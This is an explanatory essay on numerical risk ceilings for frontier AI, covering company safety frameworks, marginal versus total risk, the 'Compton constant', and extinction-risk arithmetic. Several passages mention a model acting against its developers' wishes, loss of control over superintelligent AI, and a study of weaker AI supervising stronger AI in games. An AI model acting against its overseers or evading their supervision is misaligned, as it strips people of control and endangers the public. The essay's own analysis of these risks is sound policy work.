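The leading companies have their own policies, which the new laws partly turn into legal commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind's framework similarly requires reducing the risk to an acceptable level, and relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Neither company gives a number for "sufficiently" or "acceptable".

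Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The rewritten policy of February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The company now publishes safety plans and regular reports on the risks from its models.

Such reports can be detailed and still leave the size of the risk vague. In an October 2025 trial report, Anthropic described the risk that one of its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes as "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100, and another 1 in a million. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, those probabilities would mean 80 million and 8,000 expected deaths.

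OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided the company says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition can still allow a large total risk. Suppose five companies each believe that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe as long as any of them continues. Each can correctly conclude that it adds nothing to the risk, because stopping alone would change nothing, so all five continue. Koessler and colleagues warn of this problem with limits on *marginal* risk, the extra risk that one company adds. A limit on the total risk would stop all five, but a regulator would have to set it.

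### Proposals for a numerical ceiling

Stuart Russell's comparison with nuclear reactors suggests a limit on annual risk of about 1 in 10 million. For extinction, that limit would allow 800 expected deaths a year and is a thousand times stricter than the British limit on individual risk.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate what he calls the *Compton constant*, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton's supposed limit of three in a million on the risk from the first atomic bomb test. Tegmark's own estimate was above 90%, more than 300,000 times that limit. He told the Guardian in May 2025 that it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and hoped that similar answers from several companies would create the political will for international rules.

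Tegmark and three students tested how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four games. With a fixed gap in skill, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in the others. The experiment is useful because it measures part of what would otherwise be a guess. But the games only loosely resemble real supervision, and the result depends on the skill gap and on one method of control. The result also isn't a yearly risk, so a regulator would also need to know when anyone will build such a system to compare it with Russell's ceiling.

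*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for a ceiling of zero. If people accept a risk of extinction whenever the benefits look good, the risks add up until extinction is almost certain, so they must refuse at some point, and anyone who puts off refusing once can put it off forever. The arithmetic is right for a constant risk. At 1% per decade, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never reaches 2%. The argument is a good reason for a ceiling that falls quickly, but it doesn't show that the first risk must be zero. A commenter adds that AI developers hope success would end the series of gambles by making the world permanently safer. The essay allows an exception if AI would lower the overall risk of extinction.

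Critics of any ceiling can point to the dispute over bird flu, in which an expert with a stake in the research reached an estimate of once in 33 billion years by steps that each looked reasonable. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake could surely do the same. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate, partly external assessors estimate each stage of a scenario, so that no one person can steer the total, or having the regulator make its own estimate. Both remedies would help with deliberate bias but would do less about a mistake that all the assessors share.

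Even honest estimates may be too rough for a precise ceiling. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is 700 times the bottom, even though they had accident records to start from. A regulator could still use a ceiling to rule out extreme cases. If a company's own staff put the risk of extinction at 10% and their estimate was 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 1 in 10,000, the yearly British limit for the public. To claim that the risk was below the limit, the company would need evidence that its staff had overestimated it by more than that.

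A ceiling also wouldn't account for what people lose when a company can't meet it. Shipping regulators have addressed this by calculating aviation's economic benefit per death it causes, then using that ratio to decide how much risk ships may pose. They measure the benefit mainly by revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may still need some cost-benefit analysis of this kind, because no existing industry offers comparable benefits.

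A national ceiling also doesn't bind rivals abroad, just as the American pathogen policy doesn't bind private laboratories. The risk could even rise if a ban moves the work to a country with worse safety standards, a possibility that Lipsitch and Inglesby raised about flu research. Some people in American AI companies argue that they must keep building so that China doesn't use AI to dominate the world. *On extinction risk over time and AI* accepts that this could justify a risk of extinction, but only if Chinese domination is likely and would be worse than extinction. That condition is very hard to meet, because people can outlast a dictatorship. The more ordinary worry, that a competitor would build the same system less carefully, doesn't depend on it. A government that shares this worry has a reason to seek a ceiling that other countries also accept.
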